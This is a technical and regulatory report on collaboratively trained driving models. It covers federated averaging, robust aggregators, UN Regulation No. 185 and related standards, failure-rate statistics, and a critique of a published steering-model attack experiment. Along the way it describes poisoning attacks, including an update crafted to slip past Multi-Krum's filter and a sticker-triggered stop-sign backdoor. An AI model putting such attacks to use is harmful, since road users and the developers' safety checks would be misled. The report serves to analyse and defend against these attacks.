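# Robustness requirements for collaboratively trained models in automated driving and other safety-critical uses

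## How a model is trained collaboratively and how it can go wrong

In collaborative machine learning, several data owners train one model without sharing their data. The model is usually a neural network, which can be treated here as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as a steering angle. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinarily, a developer gathers all the examples in one data centre. In collaborative training, each participant, such as a car, company or hospital, trains on its own examples and sends out only the changed weights or the change itself, known as its update. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, Farhadkhani (2025) includes both federated learning, where a server combines the updates, and decentralized learning, where participants exchange them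 directly.

Google first used collaborative training for its phone keyboard, where a bad model causes typos. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, name autonomous driving and medicine as fields where wrong outputs threaten lives. Any contributor can change the shared model, and no one can inspect all the data behind those changes.

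### One round of training

The name "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging, both come from a Google team, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The algorithm repeats one cycle, called a round, many times over. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, break the round into five steps:

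1. The server selects some of the participants that are available. A phone, for instance, may have to be idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current weights.
3. Each participant runs gradient descent on its own data. It works out, for a small batch of examples, which way each weight would have to move to shrink the error, moves all of them slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch, often for several passes through the data.
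4. The participants return their results and the server combines them, sometimes without waiting for the slowest.
5. The server updates the shared model, and the next round begins.

For phones, the survey's typical range is 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

Federated averaging combines the results by a weighted average:

w = Σ (n_i / n) · w_i

Here w_i stands for the weights that participant i returns, n_i for the number of its training examples, and n for the total number of examples in the round. If three cars with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples return 0.50, 0.40 and 0.45 for a single weight, its new value is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.44.

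If every participant took one gradient step on all its data, this average would equal the step a data centre would take on the pooled data. With many local steps, the match is only approximate, but training needs less communication. McMahan's team needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with one step per round.

Averaging two neural networks does not generally produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did markedly better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why step 2 returns all participants to a common starting point.

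In decentralized learning, each car trains locally, sends its weights to a few neighbours, and replaces its own weights with a mixture of theirs and its own. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) represents the shares in this mixture as a mixing matrix, a table in which every row and every column adds up to 1. If four cars form a ring and each gives one third to itself and one third to each neighbour, what the first car has learned reaches the car opposite after two rounds. Each car keeps its own model, and the four models should gradually converge. Training can continue if any one car drops out, and there is no central server whose failure would stop it. But each car has to judge incoming updates by itself, using only the few it receives, and somebody still has to decide what model to train and who fixes it when it breaks.

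### Why carmakers are interested, and who takes part

One reason to train a model collaboratively is privacy law, since camera footage and location traces are personal data. Another is restrictions on moving data across borders. *Federated Fleet Learning*, an AI Sweden project with Volvo Cars and the driving-software company Zenseact, cites tightening rules on data collection and international transfer, as well as the cost and delay of moving large volumes of data.

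Chellapandi and colleagues cite an estimate that each car produces 20 to 40 terabytes of raw data per day. Uploading 20 terabytes over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than 18 days. A federated learning update for a network of ten million weights, at four bytes each, is only 40 megabytes. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from federated learning, because a carmaker can select the interesting clips and upload only those, but the gap is so wide that federated learning still requires much less data to be uploaded.

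Collaborative training also helps with rare situations, because no single car encounters many accidents or much black ice, while a fleet spread over several climates encounters plenty of both. This is probably the best safety argument for it. However, Google's team thought the method best suited to tasks where the user's behaviour supplies the correct answers. Predicting the steering angle is such a task because the human driver's steering is the correct answer, but detecting pedestrians requires somebody or something to mark them in images that never leave the car.

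Collaborative training has two main settings, which differ in who takes part. In cross-device learning, the participants are many separate devices, such as a fleet of thousands of cars owned by the public. Research on this setting mostly concerns phones, with populations from a million upwards and 50 to 5,000 devices per round. Devices come and go, and the server typically does not track them individually. Cross-silo learning joins a few organisations that know one another, usually between 2 and 100 according to Avent and colleagues. These organisations take part in most rounds and are identified by name. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that the direct links needed for decentralized learning may be easier to set up between organisations than between mobile devices.

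A single bad participant may have little effect among millions of phones but a large one among ten companies. Car fleets fall in between, so figures for phones can mislead when applied to cars. With 100 million phones and 1,000 taking part in each of 1,000 rounds, a given phone has about a 1% chance of taking part at all. With 5,000 cars and 100 taking part in each round, a given car takes part about twenty times over the same number of rounds. A malicious owner could therefore try an attack, watch how the model changed, and try again.

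Among organisations, the protection is mostly legal. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, largely in health care and finance. All of them described established relationships under contract, and every deployment had one trusted coordinator. The contracts can set penalties, which give a cheated partner a remedy afterwards but don't stop a bad update from entering the model. The threat of penalties also does little to prevent a fault that the partner responsible hasn't noticed.

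### What one participant can do to an average

Ten cars with equal amounts of data each propose a change to one weight. If nine propose 0.1 and the tenth proposes −10, the average is (9 × 0.1 − 10) / 10 = −0.91. Applying the average moves the weight in the opposite direction from what the nine cars proposed, and about nine times as far. The median, the middle value when the ten numbers are sorted, is still 0.1.

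If the tenth car knows what the other nine will send, it can choose the average. For example, if the other nine values sum to 0.9, it can make the average 5 by sending 49.1. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that this holds for any fixed weighted sum that gives every participant a nonzero weight. One participant who knows the other updates can set the result to any value, for all the model's parameters at once. The paper borrows the term "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where it describes a participant that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.

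An extreme value like −10 is easy to spot, but a car can also distort federated averaging by overstating its number of examples, which the server cannot check because it never sees them. Suppose nine cars truthfully report 1,000 examples each and the tenth claims 91,000. The tenth car then has 91 per cent of the weight in the average, and by sending an unremarkable −0.1 it pulls the result to −0.082. The server can cap each car's share, but it is then no longer using the plain formula.

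A robust aggregator is a rule for combining updates that limits the influence of harmful ones. The simplest example replaces the average with the median. For a single weight, this works as long as most participants are honest, because the median then lies within the range of values the honest participants sent. Honest participants must be a majority in each round, not only in the fleet as a whole. Farhadkhani points out that selecting only some participants per round can increase the attackers' relative influence. If one car in ten is malicious and the server draws ten at random from a large fleet, five or more of the ten will be malicious in about 1.6 rounds per thousand, which is likely to happen at least once over a long training run.

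The median can also suppress useful updates. Suppose the tenth car is honest and is the only one of the ten that has driven on ice. Its update differs from the rest for a good reason, but it has as little effect on the median as the −10 did. This undermines one of the reasons for involving a whole fleet, which is to learn from rare situations.

### Four meanings of robustness

People who write about these systems use "robustness" for at least four things:

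- resistance to malicious participants, who corrupt their training data or their updates on purpose (this is poisoning);
- tolerance of faulty participants, who send bad updates without meaning to;
- good performance in conditions unlike the training data, such as unfamiliar weather or a worn sensor;
- resistance to manipulated inputs while driving, for instance an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference and the model gets it wrong.

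Safety engineers mostly use "robustness" to mean performance in unfamiliar conditions and resistance to manipulated inputs. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which describes a method for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, divides lack of robustness into malicious attacks on the system and natural variation such as sensor noise. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) gives examples of natural variation, including lighting, weather, image compression and gradual drift. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) recommend asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" before testing anything, but their two broad categories also concern changes to a model's inputs. A model could pass every test for fog, noise and manipulated images and still have a defect that one participant introduced during training.

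Malicious and faulty participants are a problem only in collaborative training, and they are the main subject here. A central data set can also contain poisoned or faulty examples, but its owner can inspect them. The other two problems affect any driving model, however it was trained. Collaboration can make manipulated inputs a somewhat greater threat, because every participant receives a copy of the model, which an attacker can use to design an image that fools it.

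Faults deserve as much attention as attacks. Avent and colleagues consider them generally less damaging but potentially more common. Their examples are a low-resolution camera whose output software has scaled up, a wrong label, and a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels. A developer with access to the images would quickly notice inverted pixels, but they are not directly visible on a server that receives only weights. Defences against the worst an attacker might do should in principle cover accidents too, but a faulty software release can put the same bug into half a fleet of cars overnight, and the median of the cars' updates then reflects the bug. An attacker would have to recruit or hack a majority to have the same effect.

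Honest and malicious updates are hard to tell apart, even in principle. When an honest car trains for many steps on unusual roads, its model drifts away from the other cars' models, and Farhadkhani notes that this drift is difficult to distinguish from malicious updates.

### Training before release and learning on the road

On phones, a model that is still being trained makes no live predictions. When training ends, developers evaluate the candidate models, some of them on devices that took no part in training, and check the best one by hand. They then try it on a fraction of users and release it in stages, so that they can withdraw it if it performs badly. A carmaker could do the same. Cars would contribute updates in the background while driving on an older, approved model, and the new model would control the steering only after testing.

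This separation matters for safety because a poisoned training round wastes only time and computing power if the tests catch the damage. The tests should catch a model that performs badly overall, but they are much less likely to catch a backdoor, a planted fault that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, unless the testers happen to include that feature. Staged release is also riskier for cars than for keyboards, because the first users to discover a fault will do so in traffic.

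A car that changes its own model in use gives up most of this protection. Decentralized learning is well suited to this practice. In the version that Chellapandi and colleagues describe, each vehicle deploys its own personalised model, so every car in a fleet of 10,000 may run a slightly different one. If training also continues on the road, test results apply to a model that the car no longer uses. Tamponi and colleagues cite a provision of the European Union's AI Act that requires high-risk systems that go on learning after sale to limit the risk of biased outputs from feedback loops. In a car, a feedback loop could arise if a steering model is trained to treat its own past steering as correct, which would reinforce small errors.

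## What UN Regulation No. 185 and the safety standards ask of a driving system

Approval rules determine whether a carmaker can sell a car with a collaboratively trained driving model. These rules changed on 24 June 2026, when the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on common technical rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. There are two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. In the European Union, an authority approves each vehicle type before it goes on sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The global regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes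 the United States.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027. The global regulation does not bind a country until that country puts it into national law. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, the United States will almost certainly not do so, though the text may still influence American regulators. China has used the draft as the basis for a national regulation with more detailed provisions.

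### What the manufacturer has to show

The rules set the required level of safety in words. A driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system) and notes that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objected that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. The guidance that is to accompany the rules will probably not supply any. A July proposal for its wording, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine the level of a competent driver and presumes no method to be better than another. (UNECE is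 the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum.)

Researchers have tried to quantify competent driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) refers to a method in which expert assessors grade human drivers during real drives, but covering the full variety of scenarios and Europe's different driving cultures would take a much larger programme. No number has been agreed, so no authority can reject a collaboratively trained model for failing to meet one. There is also no official limit on how much influence a bad participant may keep, so the developer has to propose and defend its own.

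According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use. A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to control safety from development through use on the road. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. In collaborative training, part of the development happens in customers' cars or at partner companies. An auditor can visit the carmaker's offices and inspect the server, but visiting 10,000 cars would be impractical.

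The safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a collaboratively trained model, one claim might be that no single car's faulty update can make the model steer a car out of its lane. The supporting argument might be that the server uses a median instead of an average, and the evidence might include a proof about medians and a simulation with one faulty car. Such a proof assumes that most cars are honest in every round, so the safety case needs separate evidence for that assumption, perhaps from the way the server selects cars and checks their identity. It also needs to show how the median of the weights affects the car's position on the road, which a proof about medians does not cover.

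All these claims apply within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The manufacturer must describe the domain's geography, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. Testing combines simulation, test tracks and real roads, and authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment put to the vote in June, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The requirement is relevant to collaborative training because most research on attacks and defences there simulates the participants, usually by dividing a data set among imaginary cars.

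After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. Each car must also carry a data storage system that records safety-related events. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the distance driven under automated control, since a count of crashes means little without it. The recordings should help to establish what a car did before a crash, but if many participants trained the model, the recordings alone would not show which training update caused the behaviour.

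Some requirements may be hard to enforce. A British paper from September 2026 identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, and assessments that have no corresponding requirement, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the UN groups' documents. The paper raised the question of whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment.

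### Training data, learning in use and responsibility

Published summaries of the rules mention no specific duty on training data, learning in use or collaborative training. The outline in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, test environments, the safety case and monitoring. Such summaries are incomplete, and the draft did contain a statement on artificial intelligence, because associations of carmakers and suppliers proposed a clarification of it in CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025). Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) describes the general approach as technology-neutral, but this does not exempt any training method. A manufacturer must identify the hazards of its system, which clearly include a participant who can corrupt the model.

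The drafting group seems to regard several of these matters as unfinished. Its second-phase work list includes system updates, "software parameter adaptation" (which might cover learning in use) and end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan has proposed first identifying the problems with end-to-end systems, including the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident, and then considering whether these systems need their own requirements. The second-phase group is due to hold its first official meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and to deliver its drafts by January 2029. Its mandate requires technology-neutral proposals, so even those drafts seem unlikely to name federated learning.

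It is also unclear who would be responsible for a model that ten companies trained together, since the rules refer to "the manufacturer" in the singular. A paper from the UK and its vehicle approval authority considers a related case, in which a supplier gets a driving system approved separately from the car. The paper lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments as expected benefits, and lists as risks that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility might be unclear. Both problems would be worse among partners who are also competitors. If a jointly trained model makes a car swerve, the carmaker that sold it may need evidence from a rival's data to find out why.

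### Unknown hazards, data and attackers

Industry standards and older UN regulations fill in some of the detail. ISO 21448, published in its current form in 2022, deals with systems that cause harm even though nothing in them is broken. For example, software may mistake a white lorry for bright sky even when the camera works as specified. The standard divides driving scenarios into known safe ones, known hazardous ones, and ones nobody has thought of yet, which may be safe or hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that few remain.

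A fleet can help find unknown hazards because its thousands of cars meet more odd situations than a test team does. Collaborative training can also create such hazards, since an honest participant's bad labels may teach the shared model a mistake that it makes only at certain junctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind but excludes cybersecurity threats, so if an attacker plants the same mistake deliberately, security engineers handle it under different rules. When a model makes a mistake, its developers may not know at first whether the cause was an accident or an attack, so the safety and security teams need the same records.

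ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (a preliminary kind of standard) published in December 2024, adapts the existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI. Under it, developers specify, build and check a data set much as they would a component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a similar data life cycle, from requirements and design through safety analysis, verification and validation to maintenance. The life cycle is meant to find gaps in the data that could make the system unsafe. For a pedestrian detector, a requirement might set a minimum number of images of children at night, and developers would verify it by counting those images and checking a sample.

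A fleet's training data are whatever the participating cars have recorded, and they change from round to round as cars join, leave or delete old footage, so there is no single data set to count. A developer could have each car report how many night images it holds and require a minimum across the fleet before a round begins. This is a reasonable substitute if the counts are not falsified and the software works. But a car with a faulty clock would report daytime images as night images, which would distort the count and possibly affect the training.

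UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, covers attacks and has applied since 2021. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for each vehicle type. It must also manage risks from suppliers, which would include partner companies that contribute to a model under contract. An annex lists threats, including attacks on the manufacturer's servers, compromised software updates and a single attacker posing as many vehicles. Such an attacker could gain the majority needed to defeat a median.

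Many of the usual protections authenticate messages, which would keep out strangers and fake cars but would not stop the owner of a real car from feeding it false data. The resulting update would still carry a registered vehicle's valid signature, which proves only which car sent it. Anyone assessing risk under Regulation No. 155 would therefore have to treat some legitimate participants as potential attackers and specify how many.

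### The UN catalogue of AI risks

A separate UN working group has begun to list the risks of AI in vehicles. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the group's April 2026 catalogue contains 23 risks across five stages of a system's life, from specification to monitoring in use. Each entry cites standards or frameworks that might help, such as ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU's AI Act. The risks include data poisoning and distribution shift (a difference between the conditions in use and those in the training data). A draft in May added a sixth group for system-wide risks, such as poor documentation and governance.

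The catalogue illustrates good practice and imposes no duties, but it is the clearest sign in the UN documents that regulators are considering data poisoning. It places poisoning under data management, which suits attacks through false training examples, but even perfect data management would not stop a participant from altering the weights it sends. Britain proposed further entries that are more relevant to collaborative training, including poorly controlled changes to AI components and risks from the AI supply chain. It also listed a lack of independence between those who develop a system and those who verify it. When nobody else can see the data held by participants in a joint project, they supply both the updates and the test results, so verification is not independent.

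### Changing a model after approval

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must identify the software version in each car, assess before every update whether it affects an approved function, and keep records. If an update does affect one, the manufacturer may need to extend its approval or get a new one.

The UN working party on automated vehicles applied the same principle to AI early on. In a discussion recorded in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to approval is itself subject to approval. The forum's later guidance, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), similarly recommends that AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. When CLEPA and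 OICA presented their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), another delegate praised it for describing a sound practice of developing, testing and freezing a model before deployment.

A federated model that the developer freezes and releases once a month fits this system, though it requires twelve assessments a year. The system does not suit cars that each maintain a personal model. If 10,000 cars each changed their weights once a week and every change counted as a new version, there would be 520,000 versions a year. The manufacturer would have to show that every model the cars might arrive at is safe, which is a much stronger claim than that one model is safe.

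The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026. Manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside their systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover the data life cycle, model development, verification, change control and monitoring. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, the plan would avoid AI test procedures for individual products and the need to re-approve model updates. That would remove a large obstacle to frequent retraining. However, a process audit can establish that a company always uses its robust aggregator, but not whether the aggregator withstands a capable attacker. The plan is so far only one country's presentation to a working group and is far from becoming law.

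The US Food and Drug Administration has another way to approve later model changes in medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. In the original application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and the risks involved. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release changes that stay within it without applying again. A similar plan for a driving model might permit monthly retraining with the same fleet if the new version passes a fixed set of tests, but require a new application for a new country or camera. For collaborative training, the plan would also have to specify who may take part and what happens when a participant is found to be faulty. Otherwise the model could change in ways nobody assessed, even if the training method stayed the same.

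### How many hours of driving prove a low failure rate

Tests in chosen scenarios can reveal faults, but only a large amount of driving can show directly that failures are rare. The calculation is simple if dangerous failures occur independently of one another and at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of driving N hours without a failure is then e^(−λN). The 95% confidence limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

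e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / N ≈ 3 / N

Thirty million hours without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in ten million hours. This is a realistic target. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), originally suggested one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis driving ten hours a day would need 300 days to accumulate thirty million hours. The same number of private cars using the system for an hour a day would need more than eight years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

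The average can also hide a higher failure rate in rare conditions. If one per cent of those thirty million hours were on ice, the fleet has driven 300,000 hours on ice, which is only enough to support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours in that condition. A model could be a hundred times more dangerous on ice than on average without having failed yet.

The calculation does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not cause failures at a constant rate. Suppose that a participant has planted a backdoor that makes the car ignore a stop sign with a certain sticker on it. If no such sticker exists during testing, thirty million hours without a failure provide no evidence about the backdoor, and the attacker can put up the stickers the day after approval. Evidence against backdoors has to come from limits on what a participant can do to the model, or from tests that search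 for triggers.

Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so using them could shorten the process for ordinary faults. They may not reveal a backdoor, which need not cause any near misses before it is triggered. European Commission researchers tested two near-miss indicators on a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both are useful warning signals, but using them to estimate how often an automated car will crash also requires assuming that its near misses lead to crashes about as often as those in the recorded data.

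Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, consider all earlier proofs and validation of a model obsolete after fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further for a particular task, because it changes the weights. Every round of collaborative training also changes the weights, so on this view the count of driving hours restarts with each release. If the 10,000 robotaxis received a new model every month, each version would drive about three million hours. Even a month without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below one in a million hours, a limit ten times higher than the target.

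That may seem too strict, since the new model usually resembles the old one. The manufacturer could try to show that the new version is no worse. It could run the new model in the background while the old one drives, and look for situations in which the new model would have failed and the old one did not. If d is the rate of such new failures, then

λ_new ≤ λ_old + d

Suppose the old model has run for thirty million hours without a failure, and the new one has run in the background for three million hours without a new failure. The upper limit on the old model's failure rate, λ_old, is then 0.1 per million hours, and the limit on the rate of new failures, d, is 1 per million, for a total of 1.1 per million. (Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so their sum is guaranteed to hold with only 90%.) Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the new version, so the old model's record hardly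 helps. Only a longer comparison, or a reason to expect few new failures, would reduce that uncertainty much.

Running the new model in the background suits a fleet that keeps its data private, because each car can compare the two models itself and send back only the disagreements. It is also much safer than putting an untested model in control. But the traffic reacts to the old model's driving, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened a few seconds after a different steering decision. A malicious car could also falsely report that the models agreed, so the developer would have to spot-check the reports with cars it controls.

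More of the evidence remains valid after retraining for parts of the car that do not learn. For example, a separate, fixed program might limit how sharply the model can steer at a given speed. Its tests remain valid when the model changes, provided that they covered every steering command a model might send and not just those of the old model. The program cannot block every dangerous command, since a gentle turn can also lead into oncoming traffic, but the safety case can still rely on its steering limit after retraining. The hazard analysis and test scenarios also carry over, after a check that the new data have not introduced new hazards.

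Every change therefore requires some work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which builds on an international specification for the safety of automated driving, lists an impact assessment, renewed verification and validation, configuration management and an updated safety case. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* recommends monitoring the new version on the road to give an early warning if its behaviour departs from that of the approved system. For a rate of one in ten million hours, though, monitoring may well give no warning before the first accident.

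### What a collaboratively trained model would need

None of these rules and standards contains a checklist for collaborative training. The list below is this report's own, based on the general duties they impose and on failure-rate calculations. It is not law, and an authority might accept less or demand more.

1. **A stated attacker and fault model.** The developer has to say how many participants may be malicious or faulty in any one round, what they know about the others' updates and whether they can cooperate. Faults need their own entry, because a limit of, say, ten per cent may be reasonable for hacked cars but not for a software bug that many cars share. The safety case then has to justify these numbers. A guarantee for up to ten per cent is worth little if nobody has a reason to believe that the true share is lower.

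2. **A bound on harm in driving terms.** Research on robust training usually measures a model's accuracy or the error in its weights. Approval depends on collisions, so the developer has to translate one into the other. Small errors can matter: at 100 kilometres per hour, a car whose heading is off by one degree moves about half a metre sideways every second. The bound should also cover the worst cases, since a low average steering error is compatible with a few fatal ones.

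3. **Coverage of rare conditions.** The evidence has to be sufficient for each important part of the operational design domain, including ice, night and unusual junctions, and not merely for the average hour. The developer also has to show that its defence against bad updates has not removed what the few cars with experience of those conditions contributed. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the International Transport Forum, adds that authorities should keep changing and randomising test scenarios, because manufacturers may otherwise tune a system to the known ones. A malicious participant who knows the scenarios could likewise design a fault that avoids them.

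4. **Traceable data and updates.** ITF recommends that the handling of training data should make it possible to identify bias, errors and contamination by attackers. In collaborative training, this means recording who took part in each round, with which software and sensors, and which release contains the result, even where the data themselves stay private and are harder to audit. If a camera fault comes to light in June, the developer can then find every model that the affected cars influenced since the fault began, and retrain without them.

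5. **Validity under real communication.** A defence that works when every car answers on time may fail on a mobile network. Suppose that the server selects 100 cars, of which 10 are malicious, and that only 40 answer before the deadline. If the malicious cars always answer, their share rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The proof or experiment in the safety case has to include such losses and delays, or the developer has to show that the server discards a round when too few cars reply.

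6. **Renewed evidence for each release.** Every new version needs its own tests and an updated safety case that states which older evidence still applies, and why. For a fleet whose cars adapt their models individually, the developer would instead need evidence that covers every version the cars can reach, for instance through fixed limits on how far a car may move from the approved model and tests of what can happen within those limits.

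## The steering experiment: three robust aggregators and one malicious car

A safety case for a collaboratively trained driving model would probably rely on a robust aggregator to keep bad updates from doing harm. Raynal and Troncoso, of the Swiss university EPFL, tested three robust aggregators on a steering model with one malicious car among eleven. With all three, the finished models steered straight ahead or turned far too little. In their paper, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, they also argue more generally that the two usual kinds of robust aggregator cannot remove the risk of manipulation without stopping participants from learning from one another.

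The driving test is weaker evidence than it appears from its headline numbers. The general argument is stronger, but it isn't enough to establish Raynal and Troncoso's conclusion that these aggregators are unsuitable for autonomous driving.

### Judging an update by its distance

Ideally, a server would reject any update that could cause a large error in some road scene. It cannot check this, because it would have to run the new model on every possible scene, and the participants have seen only some of them. Aggregators therefore measure something simpler. Most of the published ones measure how far an update θ lies from a reference θ*, and accept it if the distance is below a threshold δ:

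distance(θ, θ*) < δ

The distance is usually the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The main choice is what to use as the reference.

Multi-Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares the updates with one another. The server assumes that at most f of the n participants are malicious. It scores each update by summing the distances to its n − f − 2 nearest updates, then averages the n − f updates with the lowest scores. Suppose seven cars propose changing one weight by 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.30 and −10, and the server allows for two malicious cars, so each score uses the three nearest updates. The five cars around 0.10 score between 0.04 and 0.06, the car at 0.30 scores 0.57, and the car at −10 scores more than 30. The server drops the 0.30 and the −10, and the average of the rest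 is 0.10.

Like the median, Multi-Krum can discard an honest car's unusual experience, here perhaps that of the car at 0.30. A more careful attacker would send 0.125 instead of −10. That update scores 0.045, so the server accepts it, drops the honest update of 0.08, and computes an average of 0.109.

RoFL compares each update with a fixed reference, an update of zero, and accepts any update whose overall size is below a limit. Cryptographic proofs let the server enforce the limit without seeing the updates. The limit restricts the size of a change but not its direction. The steering network in the original driving study had 317,729 weights, so with a limit of 1, a car could change every weight by about 0.0018 or a single weight by 1.

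Self-centered clipping is a rule for decentralized learning. Each car takes its own update as the reference, and shrinks distant updates instead of rejecting them:

θ′ = θ_own + min(1, δ/d) · (θ − θ_own)

Here d is the distance between the neighbour's update θ and the car's own. With δ = 1, clipping moves updates at distances 4 and 4,000 straight back towards the car's own update, to distance 1. The car then averages the clipped updates. This limits the influence of a malicious neighbour, but it applies the same limit to an honest neighbour from a snowier region.

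Raynal and Troncoso's classification puts the median in the same family, but they did not test it.

### Eleven cars, one of them malicious

The attacker in the experiments waits until it has seen the other participants' updates, then sends one designed to cancel them and leave a model of its choice. In every test, that model was a network whose weights are all zero. Such a network gives the same output whatever the camera shows, and in the steering task that output is zero degrees.

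The steering task comes from *Deep Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2021), which used recordings of real drives published by the online education company Udacity. The recordings pair each image with the human driver's steering angle. A small network called FADNet learned to predict the angle from the image, using about 39,000 images spread over eleven simulated cars. Raynal and Troncoso kept the network and the eleven cars but made one car malicious. They divided the images evenly among the cars, which should be the easiest case for an aggregator because honest cars with similar data send similar updates.

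Both papers measure the root-mean-square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones:

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (predicted angle − true angle)² )

Under attack, the error stopped falling at around 0.25 with all three aggregators, more than double the 0.107 in the original paper. That paper's other results make this comparison harder to interpret.

| Steering model | Training | Error |
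|---|---|---|
| Random angles | none | 0.301 |
| Constant angle | none | 0.209 |
| FADNet | all images in one place | 0.142 |
| FADNet | federated, with a server | 0.151 |
| FADNet | decentralized | 0.107 |
| FADNet under attack (Raynal and Troncoso) | three robust aggregators | about 0.25 |

Multi-Krum and RoFL run on a server, so the natural comparison for them is 0.151, not 0.107. The 0.107 is a little odd, because training on the pooled images should normally do at least as well as training on the same images in eleven separate portions, yet here it did much worse. *Reducing Non-IID Effects in Federated Autonomous Driving with Contrastive Divergence Loss* (2023) reports 0.162 for the same network, also with eleven participants, on a data set called Udacity+.

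The row for a constant angle is more of a problem. *DroNet* (Loquercio et al., 2018), the source of this baseline, defines it as always predicting an angle of zero and reports an error of 0.2129. Raynal and Troncoso's plots show that Multi-Krum and RoFL also ended with models that always predict zero, so those models should have had an error of about 0.21 on the original test images. Their error was about 0.25, so the test images were probably different, with sharper turns, and the comparison with 0.107 mixes results from two test sets.

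Raynal and Troncoso also give no attack-free run for comparison. They trained for 300 rounds instead of the original work's 3,000, and in their text they compare the result only with the original figure. With a tenth of the training, the network might have done badly even without an attacker.

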